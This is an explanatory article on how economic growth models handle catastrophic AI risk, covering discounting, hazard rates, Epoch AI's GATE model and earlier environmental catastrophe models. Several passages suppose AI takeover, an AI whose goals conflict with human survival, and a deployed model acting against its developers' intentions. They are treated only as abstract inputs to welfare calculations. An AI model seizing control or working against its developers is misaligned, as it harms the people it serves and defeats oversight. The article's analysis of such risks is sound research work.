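# Catastrophic AI outcomes and the timing of safety spending in economic growth models

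## What growth models are and what they count as a catastrophe

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output and consumption change over time. Economists have applied such models to advanced AI, and many of the results show growth several times faster than any country has sustained. Some of the models also include a chance that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the kind of AI that could raise living standards most is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

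If AI may bring both very fast growth and catastrophe, society has to decide when to pay for safety. Paying now takes resources from people who are much poorer than future people are projected to be. Waiting would leave the cost to those richer people, but the catastrophe could happen first.

### Output, investment and the planner

In the simplest growth model, an economy produces output each year, and people either consume it or invest it. Investment adds to capital (machines, buildings, computers), some capital wears out, and next year's output depends on how much capital there is. If an economy has an output of 100 and a capital stock of 300, of which 5 percent wears out each year, and people consume 75 and invest 25, then 15 of the 25 replaces what wore out and capital grows by 10. In symbols, the yearly change in capital K is Y − C − δK, where Y is output, C is consumption and δ is the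 share of capital that wears out each year. Consuming less this year would leave more to invest, so people could consume more later.

Normally this process slows down, because machines need people to work with them and investment cannot produce more people. In the models, transformative AI, which can do essentially all economically valuable work, removes that limit because computers and robots do the work themselves and the economy can build more of them. Output then grows roughly in step with the stock of machines.

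In these models, the choice of how much to consume and how much to invest usually falls to a planner, an imagined decision-maker who wants to maximise society's welfare over all future dates. In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, the planner chooses saving, investment in computing and spending on research to maximise the present value of a representative household's consumption. Epoch AI uses a planner partly to avoid arbitrary guesses about how the markets for AI will work. The planner's choice is a benchmark rather than a forecast. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that the real decision to deploy transformative AI would fall to a few political leaders or company heads, whose public record suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

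When catastrophe is possible, the planner maximises the sum over all future dates t of

e^(−ρt) × e^(−H(t)) × u(C(t)).

Here u(C) is the welfare people get from consumption C. The term e^(−H(t)) is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by date t, which is always 1 in a model without catastrophe. The term e^(−ρt) is the weight the planner gives to welfare at that date. Safety spending is another use of output that provides no consumption but reduces H.

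### What more income is worth

Most of this literature uses one family of functions for u. In the version that Growiec and Prettner use, it is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum. The parameter θ, risk aversion, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At θ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of C takes its place.

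| Consumption (subsistence = 1) | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.94 | 0.999 |
| Ceiling | none | 2 | 1 |

With θ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same 0.69 to welfare, whether the family starts out poor or rich. With θ = 1.5, each doubling adds about 71 percent of what the previous one added, and with θ = 2 it adds half. When θ is above 1, these shrinking gains add up to a finite total, so no amount of consumption can lift welfare above 1/(θ−1). This is because the exponent 1−θ is negative, so C^(1−θ) shrinks towards zero as consumption C grows, and only 1/(θ−1) remains in the formula. When θ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last.

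Growiec and Prettner run their calculations for θ between 0.7 and 2 and prefer values above 1, which match most estimates of individual behavior. They warn that the same θ governs how willing people are to move consumption between years and how willing humanity is to gamble with its existence, and that there is no obvious reason why one number should describe both.

Modelling extinction also requires choosing the constant term in u, which ordinary economics can ignore. The constant cancels out when comparing two levels of consumption, but in a choice that involves death it determines how much better life is than no life. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero and picks the constant so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. With today's consumption as the unit and θ = 2, present welfare is then 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption would raise welfare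 by only one-sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. With θ = 1 there is no ceiling, and consumption about 400 times today's level would double welfare. The choice between θ = 1 and θ = 2 therefore matters a great deal here, though it matters only moderately in a study of household saving.

### Discounting and the price of a small risk

The discount rate ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner reduces the weight given to later welfare. It applies to welfare, not money; the formula for u already accounts for an extra dollar doing less for a richer person. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.2 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, welfare 50 years from now counts 8 percent as much as welfare today, and at 0.2 percent it counts 90 percent as much.

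A constant stream of welfare that lasts forever is worth 1/ρ years of present welfare, where ρ is the discount rate. If we ignore growth, the loss from extinction is therefore equivalent to 20 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 5 percent, 100 years at 1 percent and 500 years at 0.2 percent. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no burst of prosperity before an extinction could make up for losing it.

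To compare such losses with budgets, economists need a price in dollars, and they take it from the value of a statistical life. This is the sum people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, gives a simple case: if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they pay $10 million between them and on average one of them lives who would have died. US agencies use a figure of about that size. Airbags cost American car buyers some $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life, so by this standard they are a bargain. (The newsletter also discloses that Jones, whose framework it explains, is on leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic, and that he wrote the two papers it draws on before the move.)

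The constant in Jones's utility function comes from the same figure. If the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life are worth $10 million, one year is worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that he uses for yearly consumption per person. That multiple rises as people grow richer. In his formula, doubling everyone's consumption would raise it from 6 to 6.7 with θ = 1, to 9.3 with θ = 1.5 and to 13 with θ = 2. Much of the case for paying for safety later is based on the fact that richer people have more to lose by dying and get less from an extra dollar.

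Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values the removal of a 1 percent risk of death at 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. How much of that a government should spend depends on how far the spending lowers the risk. The $10 million figure comes from how people value small reductions in their own risk of death, such as those from airbags, when the rest of the world would go on without them. Applying it to extinction requires the further assumption that it also fits a danger everyone shares.

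### From hazard to probability

Proposals and models often state the danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance per month or per year that the catastrophe strikes a world that has survived so far. Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added up over a period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year, giving a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The chance that the catastrophe strikes during the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. The difference is small over one year, but over ten years the same hazard adds up to 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, while the formula gives 70 percent.

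Halving the hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than half. Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The 75 percent figure is a judgement rather than an estimate, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety work that halved the hazard throughout would lower the probability to 50 percent. When the danger is small, halving the hazard comes close to halving the probability.

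Over very long periods, survival depends on whether H levels off. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe would reach 63 percent after a thousand years and keep climbing towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity can hope for a long future only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep H finite.

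### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

Writers on AI use the word "discontinuous" for quite different events, and the planner's problem treats them differently.

Growiec and Prettner put growth without an AI takeover of economic decisions at 1.75 percent a year, which doubles income in about 40 years. In a fully automated economy, they expect growth to move towards the historical pace of computing hardware, 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, income doubles in less than three years. A jump in growth, however abrupt, changes only the path of consumption, C. The planner still has a future to plan for, and with θ above 1, even an enormous jump adds a limited amount of welfare.

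One kind of catastrophe is *a sudden loss from which the economy recovers*. According to the figures Jones uses in his 2025 paper, Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and reduced the country's output by nearly 4 percent. Output then recovered, and society survived to spread the cost of the response over later years. Economists often represent disasters of this kind as a percentage cut in consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that this choice removes any effect of wealth, because a society ten times richer would give up the same share of its income to avoid the same percentage cut. Such a model therefore cannot show safety becoming more attractive as incomes rise.

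Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Growiec and Prettner also include futures in which people survive but remain locked in a drastically worse condition, and Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. These definitions don't fully overlap, since people who had lost control might go on living, well or badly. Extinction is easier to model because welfare after it is zero, so modelers don't have to estimate it.

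The irreversible end is the hard case, partly because there is no later income to repair the damage, which also makes insurance and compensation useless. The loss is the whole remaining sum in the planner's problem, so its size depends heavily on ρ, θ and the constant in the utility function. With a 1 percent discount rate and no growth, a disaster that cuts welfare by a tenth for five years destroys the equivalent of about half a year of present welfare, and extinction destroys the equivalent of a hundred years. A 1 percent chance of extinction is then twice as bad as the certainty of the smaller disaster. The hazard rate also can't be estimated from experience, as it can for car crashes, because no one will ever observe a second case.

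People may not know beforehand which kind of loss is coming. Growiec and Prettner describe a world that depends on an AI system for its survival, in which the system one day stops working. People would have to rebuild with their own labour and whatever technology they still understood, and they might or might not succeed.

### Three decisions

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes from confusing three decisions: whether to develop the technology, how fast to develop it, and when to pay for safety.

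*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the published version of Jones's 2023 paper, is about whether to continue or stop running AI. The planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth and carries some risk for as long as it runs, and may choose not to run it at all. Growiec and Prettner likewise compare total welfare with and without transformative AI, and find that a planner who cannot eliminate the risk may prefer the world without it.

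Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study how the speed of technological growth affects the risk of catastrophe. Moving faster through a risky level of technology can lower the total risk if the danger comes from time spent at that level, but speed matters less if the danger comes from each new advance. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. This finding concerns the pace of technology as a whole and does not imply that safety research can wait.

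*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines when to spend on safety, using a model in which an AI laboratory divides its computing power among stronger models, safety research and paying customers. The rules in Gan's paper on risk ceilings show that this decision is separate from the choice of how fast to develop stronger models. Two of the rules pause development. One gives all computing power to customers during the pause, leaving none for safety research, while the other gives safety research the computing power that the pause frees. Another rule moves computing power from customers to safety research without changing the pace of development.

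Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk. People in the model choose their spending for a first period of about ten years, and the danger occurs only once, at the end of that period. Spending in the next period would be too late to help, so the model can be used to calculate how much to spend but not to test whether waiting would be better.

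## Integrated assessment models with smooth damage or none

An integrated assessment model simulates an economy together with a physical or technical process. The name comes from climate economics, where the best-known example is DICE, which William Nordhaus built in the early 1990s and has revised several times. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a higher temperature reduces production. A planner chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions.

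In the 2023 version, by Lint Barrage and Nordhaus, the share of output that warming destroys is

D = 0.003467 × T²,

where T is the rise in global temperature above its pre-industrial level, in degrees Celsius. At 3 degrees the loss is 3.1 percent of output, and at 6 degrees it is 12.5 percent. The formula reaches a total loss only at 17 degrees. Growth continues in the meantime. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for 80 years ends up 4.9 times its original size, or 4.7 times if it then loses 3.1 percent to warming. The damage sets it back by less than two years of growth.

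With a smooth damage function, every cut in emissions has some value. Holding warming to 2 degrees instead of 3 would lower the yearly loss from 3.1 to 1.4 percent of output, so it would be worth up to 1.7 percent of output a year. In models of this kind, the best climate policy usually tightens gradually. The damage function also limits the value of protection, because avoiding all the damage from 3 degrees of warming would be worth at most 3.1 percent of output a year.

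### How GATE works

Epoch AI's GATE keeps the basic design of DICE but models AI development in place of the climate. The main difference is that AI progress only ever raises output in GATE, unlike warming in DICE, which lowers it.

The simulation starts in 2025 with a world output of $110 trillion. The planner can invest in AI by buying chips and data centers or by funding research into better chips or better algorithms. *GATE* combines the results into effective compute, the number of operations the hardware can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms make all existing hardware more useful, while better chip designs help only with chips bought afterwards. Rapid expansion is expensive because the supply chain for chips is hard to scale up, and 30 percent of the hardware wears out each year.

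The planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. More training lets the systems do more tasks. By default, full automation takes a training run of 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. Letting a trained system compute for longer on each task can reduce this requirement by a factor of about 300. About 10 percent of tasks count as automated from the start, and this share begins to rise at roughly 10^30.5 operations. Each further tenfold increase in training automates about another seventh of all tasks. The default requirement for full automation comes from a study that used the human brain and evolution as reference points, and Epoch AI regards anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations as plausible.

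Automation then raises output, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Suppose AI could supply unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and people went on doing the rest. With the default settings and a fixed capital stock, GATE's production formula gives a 50 percent increase in output. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks, output would nearly double. With nine-tenths of tasks automated, output would be ten times as high if displaced workers did not move and about 45 times as high if they did. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when few tasks still need people.

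Finally, the higher output funds more investment, which brings automation sooner. Each year the planner splits output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

The main economic settings are close to those in ordinary growth models:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (ρ) | 5% a year | 3% to 7% |
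| Risk aversion (θ) | 1.45 | 1 to 6 |
| Weight of capital in production | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Ease of replacing one task with another (lower means stronger bottlenecks) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Yearly population growth | 0.25% | −1% to 2% |

According to Epoch AI, the results depend more on the technical settings, mainly how much computing power full automation requires, how early partial automation begins, and how much progress research produces.

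### Projected growth and investment

Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025 and reported simulated growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year during automation. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy can build enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when the model was released, and most of it comes before AI has produced much value.

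Potlogea and Ho (2025), who had both worked on the model, gave more detailed results three months later in *AI and explosive growth redux*. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. For growth to exceed 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, AI has to automate between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, so they turned on three optional features that slow growth. One reduces the return on research tenfold, to represent benefits that the firm paying for the research cannot capture. Another makes investors uncertain, with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving out of automated tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when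 AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

The investment figures are even further from what happens in practice. By default, the best AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. (The March announcement gave 20 percent.) The reduced return on research barely changes this, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho attribute these large sums to the value of full automation, since workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year and AI would take over much of their work. They list several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including expected regulation, taxes and the unknown cost of robots, but not the possibility of a catastrophe. They also allow that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

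### What GATE leaves out

In the notation used so far, the planner in *GATE* maximises the sum over all future dates t of

e^(−(ρ−n)t) × u(c(t)),

where c is consumption per worker and n is population growth. The survival term, e^(−H(t)), is missing, which amounts to assuming that survival is certain. None of the five uses of output is safety. Epoch AI discusses the model's limitations at length, including its treatment of data, labour markets, competition between firms and technology outside AI, but catastrophe is not among them.

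If someone added safety spending as a sixth use of output, each dollar of it would lower consumption and change nothing else in the equations. The planner would therefore spend nothing on safety, whatever the discount rate, degree of risk aversion or date of full automation. We couldn't infer from this result whether safety research works or how dangerous AI is. In DICE, by contrast, the value of cutting emissions depends on the damage function, and people can dispute the number in it.

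The model also leaves out any benefit from slower AI development. In *GATE*, Epoch AI suggests that users simulate limits on large training runs or taxes on hardware. In the default version, a binding limit can only reduce welfare, because the planner was free to stay below it and chose not to. A government that used this version to study such a limit would therefore see only the losses from delay.

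The $25 trillion is therefore the best investment for a world that is certain to survive. A risk of catastrophe unrelated to AI would only require the planner to give the future less weight. If AI investment itself causes the danger, the planner has a further reason to invest less, because reaching full automation sooner may also bring the catastrophe sooner. How much less depends on how the danger grows with computing power, which GATE does not model.

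### Could an existing setting stand in for catastrophe?

The discount rate is the closest thing in the model to a risk of catastrophe. A constant 1 percent yearly hazard has the same effect on the planner's choices as raising ρ by one percentage point, say from 5 to 6 percent, which is within the range that Epoch AI allows. Over the model's usual planning period of 80 years, that hazard adds up to a 55 percent chance of catastrophe. But the hazard would be just as large if no AI were built, and no spending could reduce it.

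The investor-uncertainty option lets the planner worry about bad outcomes, but the worst of these is that automation stalls and some of the investment is wasted, while the economy continues. Even the stall never happens in the simulation because, as Epoch AI explains, automation always reaches the highest level investors had thought possible.

Lowering the return on research reduces AI investment, as a tax on dangerous research might. But Epoch AI uses this setting to model the opposite problem, in which firms do too little research because others share the benefits. The setting also does not affect spending on chips and data centers.

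GATE contains one smooth penalty that resembles DICE's damage function, and it slows growth but cannot end it. Computers give off heat, so usable computing power levels off as the stock of hardware approaches a physical limit, which *GATE* sets at 2 × 10^38 operations a year by default. When the hardware's nominal capacity equals the limit, half of that capacity is usable.

To include extinction properly, a modeler would have to add the survival term and reset the constant in the utility function. GATE's formula for u works well for choosing between levels of consumption, but if consumption is in dollars and θ is 1.45, the average worker's welfare today is already about 99 percent of its upper limit. If the welfare of the dead is set at zero, a planner using this formula would refuse almost any extinction risk in exchange for growth, only because of the unit used to measure consumption. Jones's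 way of setting the constant avoids this problem.

### The last stage of automation

Epoch AI built GATE to study the period leading up to full automation and warns that the model's predictions are likely to be poor near that point and afterwards. This is because the only important use of training in GATE is to automate more of the tasks people do now, so the planner stops training once AI can do all of them. Real developers might well continue, because some valuable tasks may be beyond human ability.

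The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, his review for Epoch AI, considers this kind of simplification fatal. He argues that GATE in effect leaves out AI that is faster or better than people, which might speed up research or chip factory construction, or even bypass the existing chip industry. He found even the website's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. Greenblatt does not mention catastrophe, but his objection is relevant to it. If Jones is right that the most valuable AI is also likely to be the most dangerous, much of the risk would arise in the period that GATE models least accurately, and adding a hazard rate to the existing equations would not be enough to capture it.

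### Is the narrower scope justified?

Epoch AI gives no specific reason for leaving catastrophe out of *GATE*. In general, it leaves things out to keep the model simple enough to solve. For example, *GATE* excludes technological progress outside AI partly because including it could make growth accelerate without bound, which the solution method cannot handle. Epoch AI aimed to give economists a usable account of how AI development works and to give AI researchers an account of investment and bottlenecks. It stresses that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

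Potlogea and Ho argue for restraint for a different reason: they worry that if they keep adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable, they will have forced the model to produce the result they wanted. This is a fair concern about bottlenecks, but it does not apply to catastrophe. A survival term need not be added to make the growth figures look more plausible. It could leave the technology unchanged and affect only which path the planner considers best.

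The economist Ben Golub does raise the issue in another outside review that Epoch AI published. He points out that AI research has social benefits but also social costs, including political instability and the loss of control of weapons and biohazards. Firms bear only part of these costs, so they may be doing too much research, and slowing down could be good for society. Golub calls the study of such distortions the easiest next step for researchers who want to build on GATE. He recommends publication and praises the model's treatment of hardware and software, but criticises its assumption that people and AI will always complement each other to the same degree.

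People who worry mainly about extinction have a more basic objection: a model that assumes survival leaves out the main question. GATE's simplified world can still help us understand how parts of the real one interact. Whether a few unautomated tasks would hold back the whole economy is a question about production, and the answer is useful whatever one thinks about the risk. GATE also shows how strong the economic incentive to build AI quickly could be, which matters to anyone trying to slow AI development.

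The defence is weaker for conclusions about what society should do. Potlogea and Ho take their results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and add in parentheses that one must weigh this against the harmful side effects. Those side effects could reverse the conclusion, and GATE cannot measure them. The simulations support the narrower claim that much larger investments would pay off if AI works as the model assumes and nothing goes irreversibly wrong.

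Epoch AI plans to extend *GATE* to cover market prices, data, research outside AI and physical constraints such as electricity, but not catastrophe. Its documentation still describes the 2025 release. Some models from 2026 do include catastrophic loss, but they model a simpler economy. Growiec and Prettner take growth rates as given, and Gan models a single AI laboratory rather than a whole economy. *GATE*'s projections of computing power could supply the economic detail these models lack if someone specified how the danger depends on computing power.

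## How an abrupt catastrophe enters a model

To add a sudden end to a smooth model such as GATE or DICE, an economist can leave production alone and weight welfare at each date by the chance of surviving to it. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next 50 years, the planner counts 0.9 × u(C) for that date. The sum over all dates is survival-weighted welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)) dt, where M(t) = e^(−H(t)).

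Here M(t) is the survival probability and H(t) is the cumulative hazard. In DICE, the damage from 3 degrees of warming lasts only while the temperature stays that high. A fall in M lowers expected welfare at every later date, because M can never rise.

### A hazard that nobody can change

A constant hazard rate m adds to the discount rate ρ, because M(t) is then e^(−mt), and multiplying it by the discount factor e^(−ρt) gives e^(−(ρ+m)t). At a discount rate of 2 percent, a hazard of 1 percent a year lowers the value of a steady stream of welfare from 50 years' worth to about 33.

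A planner who expects a shorter future uses more now. Suppose a society lives off a fixed stock of a resource and its welfare is the square root of its consumption. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the best plan uses the remaining stock at a rate of 4 percent a year. If an asteroid might destroy the society, with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the best rate rises to 6 percent.

Growiec and Prettner account for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other dangers unrelated to AI by raising the discount rate. Natural dangers raise it only slightly, by less than a thousandth of a percentage point if humanity would last a few hundred thousand years on average facing them alone. This method stops working if AI changes the background danger, for example by helping people develop vaccines or design pathogens.

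### A hazard that depends on what society does

Suppose a new technology would raise welfare by 2 percent for as long as the world lasts. If it is safe, adopting it raises the planner's total from 50 years of welfare to 51. If it also creates a hazard of 0.04 percent a year, the total falls back to 50 and the planner gains nothing by adopting it. But if the same hazard existed with or without the technology, the planner would adopt it. Raising the discount rate by 0.04 percentage points for both options would therefore give the wrong answer when the technology causes the hazard.

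Environmental economists modeled abrupt catastrophes long before anyone applied growth models to AI. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, asked how fast society should use nuclear power if radioactive waste is fairly harmless up to some uncertain level and deadly beyond it. In this model, pollution does harm only by changing the probability of a disaster that cuts consumption to zero.

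Cropper first looked at a disaster that ends when pollution falls below the critical level, which itself varies randomly over time. A 10 percent chance of being in the disaster at any moment lowers society's welfare by 10 percent, so 50 years of present welfare become 45. An irreversible hazard of 10 percent a year would leave only about 8. Even with a reversible disaster, the best policy can depend on how polluted the world already is. Once pollution has passed the most likely trigger level, each further increase adds less to the probability of disaster, so a small clean-up reduces the risk only slightly. There may then be two long-run states to choose between, one cleaner and poorer than the other, whereas the smooth pollution models of the time had only one.

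For the irreversible case, Cropper used a resource of unknown size with no substitute. When it runs out, consumption is zero forever. If people knew the size, then with the same square-root welfare and 2 percent discount rate, they would start by using 4 percent of the stock a year and taper off so that it never ran out. If they don't know the size, and each further ton they extract is equally likely to be the last, then under Cropper's formula they would use 2 percent of the expected stock every year, without tapering off. They begin more cautiously, but a stock of the expected size is gone after 50 years. Cropper concluded that uncertainty may leave later generations worse off, even though it gives people a reason to conserve.

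In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) studied an irreversible collapse that society can avoid. In their model, higher pollution never lowers the risk, and pollution changes over time through a natural renewal process. Gan groups this work with other models, including that of Polasky and colleagues (2011), in which the planner controls a stock that sets the probability of catastrophe.

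### Thresholds that nobody can see

The climate may have a tipping point, a level of greenhouse gases that triggers an abrupt change. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, assumed that such a level exists but that nobody knows where it is. Under this assumption, if the world has already reached a certain level and nothing happened, staying there is safe, and only moving to a higher level is risky.

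Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 6.5 degrees of warming. Going from 1.5 to 2 degrees then carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, whether it takes ten years or a hundred, and staying at 2 degrees afterwards adds no further risk.

Tsur and Zemel found that the best policy then has a range of steady pollution levels instead of one. If pollution starts within this range, society should hold it there by keeping emissions equal to the amount that nature removes. If it starts below the range, society should let it rise only to the bottom of the range, which is lower than the level it would choose if there were no threshold. If it starts above the range, society should reduce it to the top of the range. The threat is therefore a reason to limit increases to levels society has not yet reached, but it gives no extra reason to retreat from levels society has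 already survived.

Their later survey, Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, contrasts this with events that have a truly random trigger, such as a disease outbreak that depends on both pollution and the weather. A society facing such an event remains in danger even if it holds pollution constant, and its survival so far does not show that it will be safe next year.

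### Why the threat can call for less caution

The same survey gives a more general form of the planner's problem, which allows for life after the event:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × [u(C(t)) + m(t) × v(t)] dt.

Here v(t) is the value of everything that follows if the event happens at date t. If the event is extinction, v is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If it is a climate tipping point that permanently lowers welfare by a tenth, v equals 45 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 2 percent. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year then lowers the total from 50 years to 48, while the same hazard of extinction lowers it to 33.

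If the catastrophe would leave nothing behind and nobody can affect the hazard, the planner should use resources faster, as in the asteroid example. But if using them raises the hazard, the planner also has a reason to hold back. Tsur and Zemel (2007), in *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks*, describe both effects in terms of the discount rate, which the hazard raises but also makes dependent on climate policy. According to their survey, being able to lower this rate usually favours conservation, though Cropper's resource example shows the outcome can be mixed.

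Even a fixed hazard may call for more saving if the savings would survive the event and help people afterwards. For example, a town that cannot prevent a flood can still store food on high ground. In a more recent review, *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2021) find that the best response depends strongly on the trigger, on what follows the event and on the form of the damage. We therefore can't tell whether a threat of collapse justifies more or less caution just from knowing that it is irreversible. The review also covers recent attempts to build such events into large climate models.

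### The forms used for AI

Models of AI usually set v to zero and differ mainly in when the danger arises.

The simplest form is a one-time risk of extinction when the AI is deployed. If the chance of extinction is p, the survival probability M falls from 1 to 1 − p on the first day and stays there. Jones treats the risk as a one-off event, and Growiec and Prettner use this form for an AI whose goals conflict with human survival from the start.

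Another form puts extinction at a fixed later date T, so that M is 1 until then and 0 afterwards. Growiec and Prettner explain how such a delay could arise. An AI might aim to maximise some measure of consumption that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air. People would then survive only until the AI discovered how to produce the rest without it.

Patience has opposite effects in these two forms. A more patient planner accepts a larger gamble on the first day, because the long future after a win counts for more, but insists on a later date T, because the years lost after T also count for more. The next section discusses how large a gamble is tolerable.

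### Danger that mounts with consumption

Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that builds up as the economy grows, through pollution, new weapons or people's gradual loss of agency. They took the idea from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in whose model the hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety spending. Growiec and Prettner leave out safety spending. They assume that an AI took control, with its goals already fixed, before anyone realised that growth was dangerous, so it does nothing to reduce the danger.

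In the logarithmic version, the hazard rate is

m = ε × log C,

where C is again consumption as a multiple of subsistence and ε sets the strength of the danger. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly hazard. Suppose ε is 0.001 and consumption grows by 30 percent a year, starting for simplicity from subsistence. After 50 years the hazard has reached 1.5 percent a year, and the chance that the catastrophe has already happened is 31 percent. Humanity survives for 72 years on average. Extinction is certain in the end because the hazard never stops rising.

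In the capped version, the hazard approaches an upper limit m̄ however rich people become:

m = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C−1))),

where ζ, which Growiec and Prettner set at 0.00005, controls how quickly it gets there. For both versions, they calculated the largest danger at which the planner would still prefer a world run by AI to one without AI takeover and with growth of 1.75 percent. These are their results for a discount rate of 3 percent and AI-driven growth of 30 percent, with a last column that converts the cap into an approximate expected lifespan:

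| Risk aversion (θ) | Largest acceptable ε (logarithmic) | Largest acceptable m̄ (capped), per year | Expected survival at that m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0048 | 8.9% | 11 years |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 1.7% | 60 years |
| 1.5 | close to 0 | 0.009% | 11,000 years |
| 2 | close to 0 | 0.00004% | 3 million years |

With θ = 0.7, the planner would accept extinction in about 11 years on average in return for very fast growth until then. With θ = 2, the planner would accept almost no danger. When θ is above 1, faster growth hardly raises the risk the planner would accept. Raising growth from 5 to 40 percent a year increases the highest acceptable risk about sixfold at θ = 1, but only from 0.004 to 0.009 percent at θ = 1.5.

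The low figures for θ above 1 are less reliable than they look because they depend on the ratio of current consumption to subsistence. Growiec and Prettner's results for a one-off risk imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, whether θ is 1, 1.5 or 2. That is plausible in dollars a year but not as a multiple of subsistence. At θ = 1.5, it puts present welfare at 99.5 percent of its ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. With this starting consumption, the capped hazard also begins at 90 percent of its limit, so it hardly rises.

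If people consumed 50 times subsistence instead, the same formulas would give a maximum acceptable risk of roughly 0.5 percent a year at θ = 1.5, about 60 times the published figure. A more risk-averse planner would still accept less risk, but the claim that almost no risk is acceptable would need better support for the assumed starting level of consumption.

If the danger follows the logarithmic version, a planner with θ = 1.5 should still develop AI when the danger is small enough, because the extra growth is then worth more than the expected loss. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that this planner should never develop AI, which is slightly too strong. Their algorithm could not distinguish the acceptable ε from zero, but a rough calculation with their own starting value gives about 0.000004, or a hazard of 0.004 percent in the first year.

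### State hazard and step hazard

In both versions, the danger in a given year depends on how rich people are that year, not on how fast they became rich. When danger of this kind comes from technology, Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in calling it state hazard. It accrues for each month spent at a given level of technology. For example, an AI model might act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use, so the danger grows with the number of days. Step hazard accrues for each advance to a new level, however long the advance takes. It includes the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The hidden climate threshold works the same way.

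Without any protection from safety research, cumulative hazard over a period of development is

H = ∫ [h(F) ÷ speed] dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where F is the level of technology, h is the state hazard per month at that level and k is the step hazard per unit of progress. Speed appears only in the state-hazard term. If developers move half as fast, they spend twice as long at every level, so total state hazard doubles and total step hazard stays the same.

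Suppose that development takes 20 months at full speed, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2:

| Speed | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Total (H) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Full | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Half | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 45% |

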